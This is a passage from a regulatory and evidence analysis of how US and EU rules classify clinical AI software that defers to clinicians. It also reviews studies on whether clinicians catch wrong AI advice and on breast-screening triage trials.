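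### Why abstaining does not excuse image analysis or urgency

Criterion 1 excludes software that analyses medical images, even if it sometimes declines to answer. A program that examines a chest X-ray, finds it too blurred and abstains has still analysed the image. The maker could meet the criterion by having a radiologist read the X-ray and giving the program the written report instead of the image.

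The EU also assigns a higher class, but because of the diagnosis rather than the image. Rule 11 does not mention images, so reading one does not change the class by itself. However, a program that uses the image to diagnose pneumonia now diagnoses a serious condition as well as recommending a drug. The strictest applicable rule governs, so the diagnosis sets the class for the whole program. Abstaining on unclear images does not change the class, because the program is still intended to diagnose pneumonia.

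A deferral feature can even bring a program under closer regulation. Suppose the maker of the antibiotic program adds a check of hourly oxygen and heart rate readings so that the program defers whenever a patient is getting worse. The FDA counts those readings as a pattern, so the maker would lose enforcement discretion. That discourages a useful safety feature, but the FDA has a reason to examine it, since a faulty check could reassure staff about a patient who is deteriorating.

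Urgency causes a similar problem. International guidelines have called for antibiotics within an hour when septic shock is likely. A program that abstains on difficult sepsis cases doesn't give the doctor more time to check its recommendations on the others. When it abstains, the doctor may have lost time waiting for it. The FDA treats a sepsis alarm as a device partly because of this urgency, and it would probably also treat a program that names a drug for suspected sepsis as a device.

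However, Faruq and Deoras explained that neither an acute care setting nor a population of intensive care patients makes software a device. They added that a recommendation about harm within 24 hours does not always fail Criterion 4, though the guidance's example of a 24-hour heart prediction might suggest otherwise. The same antibiotic program could therefore remain under enforcement discretion if doctors used it for a stable intensive care patient and had time to check it.

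In the EU, suspected sepsis moves the program from the serious row of the grid to the critical one. The program would then be class IIb if it drives the doctor's decision, or class III if it counts as treating the patient. Class III seems more likely, because the doctor is expected to act on the named drug immediately.

### "Refer to a specialist" is also a recommendation

A maker might think that a program gives no medical advice when it sends the patient to someone else. The FDA's examples show otherwise:

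- **Low bone density.** Software reads a radiologist's report and lists follow-up options, including referral to a specialist. It can be Non-Device CDS.
- **Chronic back pain.** Software recommends a single course of care, such as referral to a spine surgeon. It is a device under enforcement discretion.
- **Irregular heartbeat.** Software analyses five successive heartbeat intervals, identifies a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up testing. It is a device that the FDA will oversee.
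- **Stroke.** Software uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. It is also a device that the FDA will oversee, because the advice is specific and time-critical.

The FDA applies the same tests to a referral as to any other advice: which data the software used, whether it offers a choice, and whether the clinician has time to check.

The antibiotic program's message "No recommendation: allergy history missing" contains no claim about the patient's illness. But "Refer to an infectious disease specialist: possible resistant infection" suggests a diagnosis and a next step, so it needs its own evidence, and in the EU it could count as driving the patient's care. Makers should probably describe the two kinds of message separately in the statement of intended use, because developers trying to make a deferral message more helpful can easily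 turn it into a diagnosis.

### The answered cases set the class

Suppose the version that places orders handles 1,000 patients, ordering a drug for 800 and deferring 200 to a doctor. Its class depends on the 800 orders, and the maker cannot argue that the 200 deferrals make the program only partly autonomous overall. Raising the threshold so that the program ordered drugs for only 100 patients would not lower the class, because each order could still do the same harm.

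Deferral can lower the class if it narrows the intended purpose. Suppose the maker restricts the ordering program to simple bladder infections in otherwise healthy adults, and the program refers everyone else to a doctor. If the authorities accept that this condition is non-serious, the program falls from class IIb to class IIa on the EU grid. This works because the maker can specify in advance which patients are excluded. Deferring only when confidence is low does not lower the class, because the program could still answer for a very ill patient if its confidence was high.

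The risk class can also depend on whether a clinician or the program excludes the patients. If a nurse confirms that a patient has a simple infection before opening the program, the program only has to choose a drug. But a program that itself screens out patients who may have sepsis is looking for early signs of a critical condition, and software that does this to guide care is class IIb on the EU grid. Adding the screening step to reach class IIa could therefore keep the program in class IIb.

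Abstentions do affect the evidence for a device. BrightHeart's fetal ultrasound software, which received a CE mark in 2026, was tested on 877 examinations and returned a result for 98.7% of them, leaving about 11 without one (Hodson, 2026, *CE Mark Granted to BrightHeart's Prenatal AI Platform*). Its sensitivity of 98.7% and specificity of 97.7% apply only to the examinations with a result. An assessor should ask how many of the other fetuses had severe defects, because if the software tends to abstain on abnormal hearts, the reported sensitivity overstates the share of defects it would find.

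### When the software says nothing

Many radiology departments use software that looks for scans with urgent findings and moves them up the queue. The absence of an alert on the other scans is also an output, because it affects when a radiologist reads them and possibly how carefully.

A delay can occur even if the software never reports a scan as normal. Suppose a radiologist spends ten minutes on each scan, and a scan showing a stroke is fifth in the queue. The radiologist would normally reach it after 40 minutes. The software misses the stroke but flags three scans further back, which move to the front. The radiologist then reaches the stroke scan after 70 minutes.

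Section 892.2080 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations puts this software in class II. The FDA created the category in 2018 for ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that alerts a specialist to possible strokes. FDA's *Product Classification* describes such software as identifying or prioritising time-sensitive images for "prespecified clinical users". Under the regulation, the software "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the standard of care remains the default for every case.

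Makers must also report the algorithm's accuracy and the effectiveness of triage, with results broken down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment, according to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, which reproduces the regulation. The regulation's example of effective triage is a shorter time to review prioritised images. A program could do well on that measure while patients whose strokes it missed waited longer. Measuring the delay for all patients with urgent findings, whether or not the software flagged them, would be more informative.

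A mammography program cleared under this regulation shows how much reassurance the absence of a flag might offer. Innolitics reports that the program would flag 6.37% of examinations in a screening population, with a sensitivity of 84.4%. At those rates, if 50 of 10,000 women screened had breast cancer, the program would flag 637 examinations, including those of about 42 women with cancer. The other eight would be among the 9,363 women whose examinations were not flagged. About one in 1,170 of those women would have cancer, compared with one in 200 of all the women screened.

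A radiologist who reads all 10,000 with equal care can still find the eight cancers. But a radiologist who knows these odds has a reason to read the unflagged images faster, and automation bias could then lead to a missed cancer. A hospital that stopped reading unflagged images would be using the program to rule out cancer, which its clearance does not cover. The program is cleared to set priorities "within the standard-of-care worklist".

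The FDA still requires premarket review of radiology triage software, even though a radiologist is supposed to read every scan. A petition filed in October 2025 asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* lists triage software among them. The FDA refused in a letter dated 1 April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency was concerned about variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. It also held that earlier clearances of similar devices did not remove the need for review. The decision makes it hard to argue that a program should be exempt from review just because it passes every case to a clinician.

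### The September 2026 order on heart disease software

In September 2026 the FDA published an order in the Federal Register classifying "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026, entry for 10 September). The order covers software whose main purpose is to send patients for further tests, so it is one of the closest things in US law to a classification for deferral.

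The category comes from Viz HCM, a program for which Viz.ai requested De Novo classification in January 2023. Viz HCM looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, in an electrocardiogram (ECG). The FDA's decision describes software that suggests the likelihood of a cardiovascular disease "for further referral or diagnostic follow-up". The software looks for a single condition, using noninvasive measurements from routine care. Its output is a basis for further testing, not a diagnosis. The category excludes software that detects irregular heart rhythms.

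The software is class II even though it only suggests that a patient may need further tests. It also could not qualify for the decision-support exemption, because an ECG is a pattern under Criterion 1.

The September order seems to have formalised a category the FDA was already using. About three weeks earlier, on 21 August 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared Tempus ECG-PH under the same regulation, also in class II. This program looks for signs of pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). Its maker intends it for patients aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness and no known history of the condition.

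Tempus ECG-PH gives a yes-or-no result, according to *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026). A "no" may influence a doctor as much as a "yes", since the doctor might then decide not to order an ultrasound scan of the heart. To guard against this, the instructions tell doctors to interpret the result alongside the patient's symptoms, history and other tests. They also warn against using the program on ECGs from patients with paced heart rhythms. The program would be abstaining if it detected those ECGs itself and withheld a result, but with only a warning, the clinic has to check for them.

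A related entry in FDA's *Product Classification*, for software that looks for coronary artery disease, includes the "presence, absence, or likelihood" of the disease in the output. The FDA therefore reviews answers of "absent" too, even if the maker advertises the program only as a way to find disease.

### Software that rules out disease

The FDA has usually not let software end an investigation by itself. Triage software may not remove scans from the queue. Under its indications, the cardiomyopathy software is "not intended to rule out HCM" or replace a full evaluation. A product like ChestLink, which issues final reports on some normal X-rays, would fit neither category and would probably need De Novo classification or premarket approval.

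In January 2024, the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps doctors who are not dermatologists assess suspicious skin lesions. It returns either "Investigate Further" or "Monitor". In the company's main study, it returned "Investigate Further" for 95.5% of 224 skin cancers and "Monitor" for the other ten or so. The doctor still decides whether to refer the patient, and must not rely on the device alone. But a doctor who is unsure may well accept "Monitor", so those missed cancers matter more than the false alarms, which a dermatologist could correct.

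IDx-DR is the main exception, because its negative result ends the year's screening, though for a disease that usually progresses slowly.

All these products are class II, so in the US the ability to rule out disease has affected the evidence and conditions the FDA requires more than the device's class. Classification in the EU is less consistent. ChestLink has a CE mark in class IIb, while Skin Analytics, a British company, announced a class III mark in 2025 for DERM, which can clear some skin lesions without a dermatologist. Missed melanoma and missed lung cancer can both be fatal, so the diseases involved may not fully explain the difference, and two notified bodies might classify similar rule-out software differently.

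### Whether deferral should count

Supporters of a lower class can point out that deferral reduces harm. In the earlier worked example, passing 200 hard cases to clinicians cut total errors from 56 to 36. A system that sorts devices by risk seems flawed if it ignores a reduction of that size. The system also gives makers the wrong incentive. In the EU, the antibiotic program is class IIa with or without abstention, but a maker that adds abstention has another function to validate, so some companies might leave it out to save money.

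Rule 11 classifies software by the harm that decisions based on its output may cause, not by how often the output is wrong, which makes it hard to argue that deferral lowers the risk class. The May 2025 draft of the EU guidance refers to serious harm being "reasonably likely", but that wording would not help much. It concerns how likely harm is once a decision rests on incorrect information, and deferral only makes incorrect information less common.

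The Commission's proposed new Rule 11 might give makers a better argument for a lower class, because its wording includes "risk of causing" and the MDR defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Makers could argue that reliable deferral lowers the probability and so should lower the class. But a notified body would then have to judge the quality of the deferral before it knew the class, and in the present system the class determines how closely the notified body examines a device. That seems a good reason to give credit for deferral in the evidence requirements rather than in the class.

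Those who argue for a higher risk class point to the cases that the program does not defer. Before a hospital installs the program, a clinician looks at every patient's scan. Afterwards, the hospital may assign clinicians only to the deferred cases, since hospitals often buy such programs to save clinicians' time. They conclude that the law should treat the program as an autonomous device for the cases it does not defer.

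This argument is persuasive when the maker designs or sells the program so that clinicians can skip the cases it answers, but weaker when the maker requires a clinician to read them all. A hospital that ignored that requirement would be using the program outside its intended purpose, and putting the program in a higher class would not necessarily stop the hospital from doing so. But if the maker advertises savings in reading time that are possible only if clinicians skip cases, a regulator should not simply accept the instruction to read them all. Such claims can count towards the intended use in both systems, so regulators could treat the program as autonomous without a new rule on deferral.

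## Whether clinicians can really check AI output

The US exemption and the EU's oversight duty both assume that clinicians who have the time and information to check AI advice will usually notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians wrong advice or recording what they do when a real program makes a mistake. Clinicians catch many but far from all of these mistakes, and the share they catch seems to depend partly on how the software presents its answer.

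### Wrong advice from language models

A randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 came fairly close to the conditions that supporters of clinician review have in mind. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources, or both. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

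The physicians given flawed AI advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Using the AI was optional, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial's main weakness is that no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

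In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 exam-style questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a program that searches medical texts and cites its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When CORA was wrong and the physician's first answer was right, the physician kept it in 31 of 48 cases (65%). The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the questions a second time.

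CORA alone answered about 86% of the eligible questions correctly, so the physicians' final answers were no more accurate than the program's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested ways of combining AI with the judgement of 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians who consulted the AI before or after forming an opinion made better diagnoses than those using conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. If clinicians could reliably tell good advice from bad, they should have done better than the AI alone. These were prepared cases, though, and a doctor treating a patient often knows things that the program does not.

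Clinicians can also reject correct AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their own correct answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 10% of the time. They resisted bad advice largely because they ignored most advice, so a high rate of rejecting wrong advice doesn't by itself show that clinicians are checking carefully.

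There is less evidence from working clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' referrals, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and the notes of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether physicians would have caught a serious mistake.

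### When software misses a cancer

The US exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images, but the EU's oversight duty and some US clearances still depend on radiologists being able to check its output.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study by Yan Chen and colleagues. Ten readers examined 60 mammography cases, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program that marks suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the program missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also made slightly fewer fixations on these images, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. That change seems too small to explain the whole drop, so readers may have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them because the program had not marked them.

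The same readers coped better with false alarms. In the cases where the program marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% unaided. A false mark gives a reader something to examine, whereas there is no prompt when the program misses a cancer. The study is small, and two-thirds of its cases were cancers, a far higher share than in real screening.

Dratsch and colleagues had found a larger effect in 2023. In their study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3%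 and 45.5%.

The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a program that is wrong 30% of the time would be a poor product. Chen's study has since found the same kind of bias with a real program. It is less clear whether experience protects clinicians from this bias. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, reports that examiners changed their decisions incorrectly 16.4% of the time after wrong AI guidance, with no significant difference between experts and other examiners.

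### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The exemption for decision support relies heavily on disclosure, so it matters whether seeing the basis for an answer helps clinicians reject a bad one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. Each diagnosed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, and some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models. About half the clinicians also saw X-rays highlighting the areas that had influenced the model.

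Biased AI predictions alone cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their baseline. With explanations that highlighted patches of the image, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlights revealed the bias, for instance by pointing to low bone density in a patient being assessed for pneumonia or heart failure. But highlighted patches are a crude kind of explanation, and a language model can set out its reasoning in words.

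In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. The step-by-step format raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI, while the other two formats did not improve it significantly.

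That result is encouraging, but better checking may not explain it. GPT-4 itself was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% for the first item when it gave a list. In cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

The finding on lists fits poorly with the FDA's 2022 argument that people accept a single answer more readily than one item on a list. When the single diagnosis was wrong, radiologists in this experiment gave the same wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time. When the first item on the list was wrong, they gave that item 63% to 80% of the time. The list's mistakes may have been on cases where the wrong diagnosis was more tempting, so the experiment does not settle the question, but it does not support the idea that a list makes clinicians more critical.

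Citations are closer to what the FDA recommends, and Chanda and colleagues' results on them are the most troubling. Physicians in their study had to judge whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had initially been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

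The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers came with persuasive citations. Doctors may also be easiest to persuade on the questions that produce plausible but wrong citations. But these physicians did review the basis for the recommendation by reading and rating each passage, and many were persuaded by text that covered the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer.

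### What clinicians do when software defers

Simulations of deferral usually assume that a clinician decides a deferred case as they would without the AI. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested a similar assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, with 198 lay people looking for animals in wildlife photographs. An AI had deferred on all the photographs, but the message shown beside them varied.

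Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers think the message made people concentrate harder. Showing the AI's uncertain prediction lowered accuracy. On photographs the AI had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 50.6% under the other messages. This suggests that software should not show its prediction when it defers, although the researchers doubted that their specific results would apply to other tasks or to experts.

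Later work with clinicians supports that doubt. Jabbour's group ran another experiment on acute respiratory failure, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians from nine US states. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, each with its own treatment. The software could defer on one condition and answer on the others. These are the results for the conditions on which it deferred, or would have:

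| | Clinician alone | Clinician shown the AI's prediction, usually wrong | Clinician told the AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. Before starting, clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have read it as a "no", or concentrated on the conditions for which they had a prediction. Bondi's participants had only one question to answer about each photograph, so they could not neglect it in favor of others.

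Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 13 points among those who had not. Experience may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The clinicians worked from written cases, and the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide when the software should defer, whereas a real program would sometimes fail to defer when it should.

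A message naming the unassessed condition and prompting the clinician to consider it might work better than "the model defers to you", but the experiment did not include one. For now, a maker cannot assume that clinicians' unaided error rate will apply to deferred cases.

### Whether clinicians check answered cases less

Clinicians who know that a program defers low-confidence cases may assume that every answer it gives is a high-confidence one. That would be dangerous when a high-confidence answer is wrong, as in 16 of the 800 answered cases in the earlier worked example. The experiment on respiratory failure could not test this because its software withheld every wrong prediction in the deferral group.

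The closest evidence comes from personal finance. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 lay people to make eight financial decisions. About half had an AI that always advised, and the rest had one that abstained twice. The researchers told the second group that their AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. In fact it abstained at random, so its advice was no better than the other AI's.

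Among people who rated themselves as financial experts, abstention raised acceptance of the advice on the last two decisions from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The self-rated experts also seemed to find the abstaining AI less tiring to use.

Clinicians probably resemble the self-rated experts more than the others. The researchers welcome the increase because experts often ignore sound advice, and it may well be a good thing when a program is right on 784 of 800 answers. But the AI in this experiment never gave bad advice, so the results cannot show whether people would also have accepted more bad advice. To test this directly, researchers could show clinicians the same wrong answers from two programs, one that sometimes defers and one that never does.

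### Loss of skill

Deferral works only if the people who receive the hard cases can still handle them. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, suggests that regular use of AI could weaken that ability. Nineteen experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres began using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI before and after this change. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those performed in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those performed in the three months after.

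This was an observational study, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The software studied also assists throughout an examination and does not defer. A program that defers might erode clinicians' skills more, because it takes away most of their practice, or less, because it leaves them plenty of practice on difficult cases. In the worked example, if loss of skill doubled the clinicians' error rate on the deferred cases, deferring would no longer prevent any errors.

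Trainees may be at greater risk, because they need to see many ordinary cases to learn what an unusual one looks like, but the evidence on this group is weak. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports that warnings about accepting AI output too early come mainly from opinion and survey papers, and that structured AI support can improve trainees' immediate performance.

### Training, displays and time

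Supporters of clinician review can attribute these results to inexperienced users, poor displays or too little time. The evidence for each explanation is mixed.

The physicians in Pakistan had training and still followed wrong advice. But the trial had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the damage.

Better displays have somewhat firmer support. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing users the AI's confidence level helped them rely on it when it was right and not when it was wrong, while written explanations made little difference. Such displays should help with borderline answers but will do less for confident errors, because they would show high confidence in a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest other designs, such as warning users when a search has found only weak evidence or requiring an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer, but have not yet tested them.

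The FDA's guidance puts great weight on how much time clinicians have. This makes sense because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. But the physicians in Pakistan had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, and none of the trials described here compared clinicians who had more time with clinicians who had less. In an earlier randomised trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians using GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. A hospital that buys software to save time may be reluctant to let clinicians use that time for checking.

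Making people answerable for mistakes might also help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying participants for accuracy made them rely less on AI and override it more often. But even when they were paid for accuracy, AI advice still made them less likely to say "I don't know" and more likely to give answers that were often wrong. A doctor affected in the same way might not refer a difficult case to a specialist.

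### What this means for the legal tests

Criterion 4 of the US exemption depends on clinicians having the opportunity to check the AI's output, so it would miss all of the following failures. The physicians in Pakistan had that opportunity and often didn't use it well. Those in Chanda's study examined the citations, and some were misled by them. Even a correct check may not be enough. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who had scored a breast image correctly still changed the patient's management to match a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

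The exemption may still be reasonable for simple software such as drug allergy alerts, since most of these experiments involved difficult diagnoses. For harder recommendations, the FDA could ask makers to measure how often clinicians catch wrong advice. This need not be expensive. If the true rate is about 65%, about 350 decisions would be enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, for example from 35 clinicians who each see ten wrong recommendations mixed in with correct ones. A real study would need somewhat more decisions, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike. Makers would also have to report how often clinicians reject correct advice, because otherwise a tool could pass even if clinicians ignored all its advice.

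In the EU, the AI Act puts a duty on hospitals as well as makers. Article 26 will require hospitals to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority. *Beyond Automation* argues that human oversight is effective only if the person also has the time, information and independence to challenge the software. Even then, clinicians may not catch its errors. Under current law, notified bodies could ask for the same measurement as part of a device's clinical evidence. For software that defers, the study should include deferred cases with the exact message that clinicians will see, because that message can change which patients go untreated.

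## Whether software defers on the right cases

The argument for limited autonomy depends on a program keeping the cases it gets right and handing over the ones it would get wrong. This is harder to test than ordinary accuracy, because someone has to check the cases the program kept, which clinicians would not normally look at. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where two recent trials had ways to check those cases.

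### Two trials in breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

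Earlier results showed that the AI group needed 44% less reading and that radiologists found 29% more cancers in it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other. The final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, concern interval cancers, which are found between a normal screening result and the next screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other.

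Those figures are 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, but it did not establish that AI reduces them. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

If the program had often given low scores to patients with cancer, more cancers should have surfaced in MASAI's AI group over the following two years. That did not happen, which is good evidence that the program ranks risk sensibly. But a radiologist read every examination, so the trial cannot show what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring ones.

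The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to testing that. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women, screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Under the AI strategy, Transpara labelled examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI, so no woman depended on the program alone.

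| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations no radiologist read | 0 | 19,917 (63.6%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found more cancers, but the rise in recalls was too large to meet the trial's limit of a 5% relative increase.

Together the two strategies found 252 cancers, and 11 of them were in the 19,917 examinations that the program had cleared, or about one in every 1,800. A random 19,917 examinations would have contained about 160 of the cancers, so the program chose far better than chance. The comparison with chance matters because more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, as *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* points out, so even a program that cleared women at random would be right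 more than 99% of the time.

The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that standard reading found. Of those, 11 were in examinations the program had cleared. It had passed the other 13 to two radiologists, who missed them even with AI support.

Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The program cleared roughly 9,100 of these and 10,800 ordinary mammograms, so its known misses come to about one in 1,000 for tomosynthesis and one in 5,400 for ordinary mammography. The number of misses is small, and radiologists may spot subtle cancers more easily in tomosynthesis, which would reveal more of the program's misses. Still, the overall rate of one in 1,800 is not a good estimate for either kind of examination.

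Eleven is also a minimum, because both strategies may have missed some of the same cancers. The trial's design does not allow a comparison of interval cancers between the strategies, but counting the cancers that later appear among the women the program cleared would give a better estimate of how often it was wrong.

### The retrospective studies that came before

Both trials build on simulations that used old mammograms. Leibig and colleagues (2022) used data from the German screening programme to test "decision referral", in which a program decides the examinations it is certain about and refers the others to a radiologist. The program was less accurate than the average radiologist when it decided every examination. When it referred uncertain examinations, the combination beat the average radiologist by 2.6 percentage points in sensitivity and 1.0 in specificity, and the program correctly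 cleared 63% of examinations as normal. So a program that is less accurate than radiologists overall can be more accurate on the examinations it decides itself.

Those figures assume that radiologists would read the referred cases just as they had originally. Leibig also worked on PRAIM, a later real-world German study of 463,094 women (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists in the study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. The radiologists still read the examinations that the program labelled normal, and the study did not randomise the women.

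Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), at Google, went a step further with CoDoC, a system that learns when to use an AI's answer and when to use the clinician's. It needs three facts about each past case: the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It never looks at the image. For each part of the range of scores, it estimates whether the AI or the clinician was more often right, and it sends new cases with similar scores to whichever did better. With invented figures for a cancer score between 0 and 1, the result might look like this:

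| AI's score | AI wrong | Clinicians wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.5% | AI: no cancer |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 25% | 12% | Clinician |
| Above 0.7 | 10% | 15% | AI: recall the patient |

This is the learning-to-defer rule described earlier, except that it uses the score in place of everything known about the patient. On UK mammograms, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. For tuberculosis, it improved results with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

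CoDoC treats two patients with the same score alike, even if clinicians are much better at diagnosing one of them. It also depends on the clinicians and the version of the AI it was fitted to, so a hospital with different staff would probably need to refit it. The CoDoC study, like Leibig's, was a simulation. The Córdoba trial is the nearest prospective test of the idea, although it used a fixed cutoff and never let the program recall a woman by itself.

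### High confidence on unfamiliar patients

Suppose a model is trained to tell pneumonia from heart failure on chest X-rays, and a hospital then uses it on a patient with a collapsed lung. The model scores the image for each of its two answers and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If some feature of the collapsed lung resembles pneumonia, the model may report pneumonia with 97% confidence, because the probability measures how much better one answer fits than the other, and both can be wrong. A program that defers to a clinician when its confidence is below 90% would therefore answer, and raising the threshold to 95% would not help.

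A separate check on the input might help software defer on the right cases. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026), a paper for the US policy group Paragon Health Institute, proposes such a check, called Digital Similarity Analysis. Before a device reads a patient's image, another program would compare the image with those the maker used to train and test the device. If the image is an outlier, the physician could decide not to use the device, seek a second check on its answer, or use the answer with less confidence.

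The similarity score would combine four measures: the image's overall similarity to the training images, the share of training images that are very similar to it, its overall similarity to the test images, and its similarity to the closest test image. Coleman would give the test images more weight because the maker measured the device's accuracy on them. The check would also detect differences between scanners and technicians, which a list of patients' ages and ethnic groups does not reveal. Makers could keep their training data confidential, and hospitals would use the check voluntarily.

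This is a more sophisticated version of the input filters described earlier, and it can also miss errors on images that look ordinary. Most of the 11 cancers in the Córdoba examinations that the program cleared were subtle, so those images may well have looked ordinary. An unusual image may also be easy to read. Coleman accepts that an outlier does not predict an error, and that researchers still have to find the thresholds that would justify a warning.

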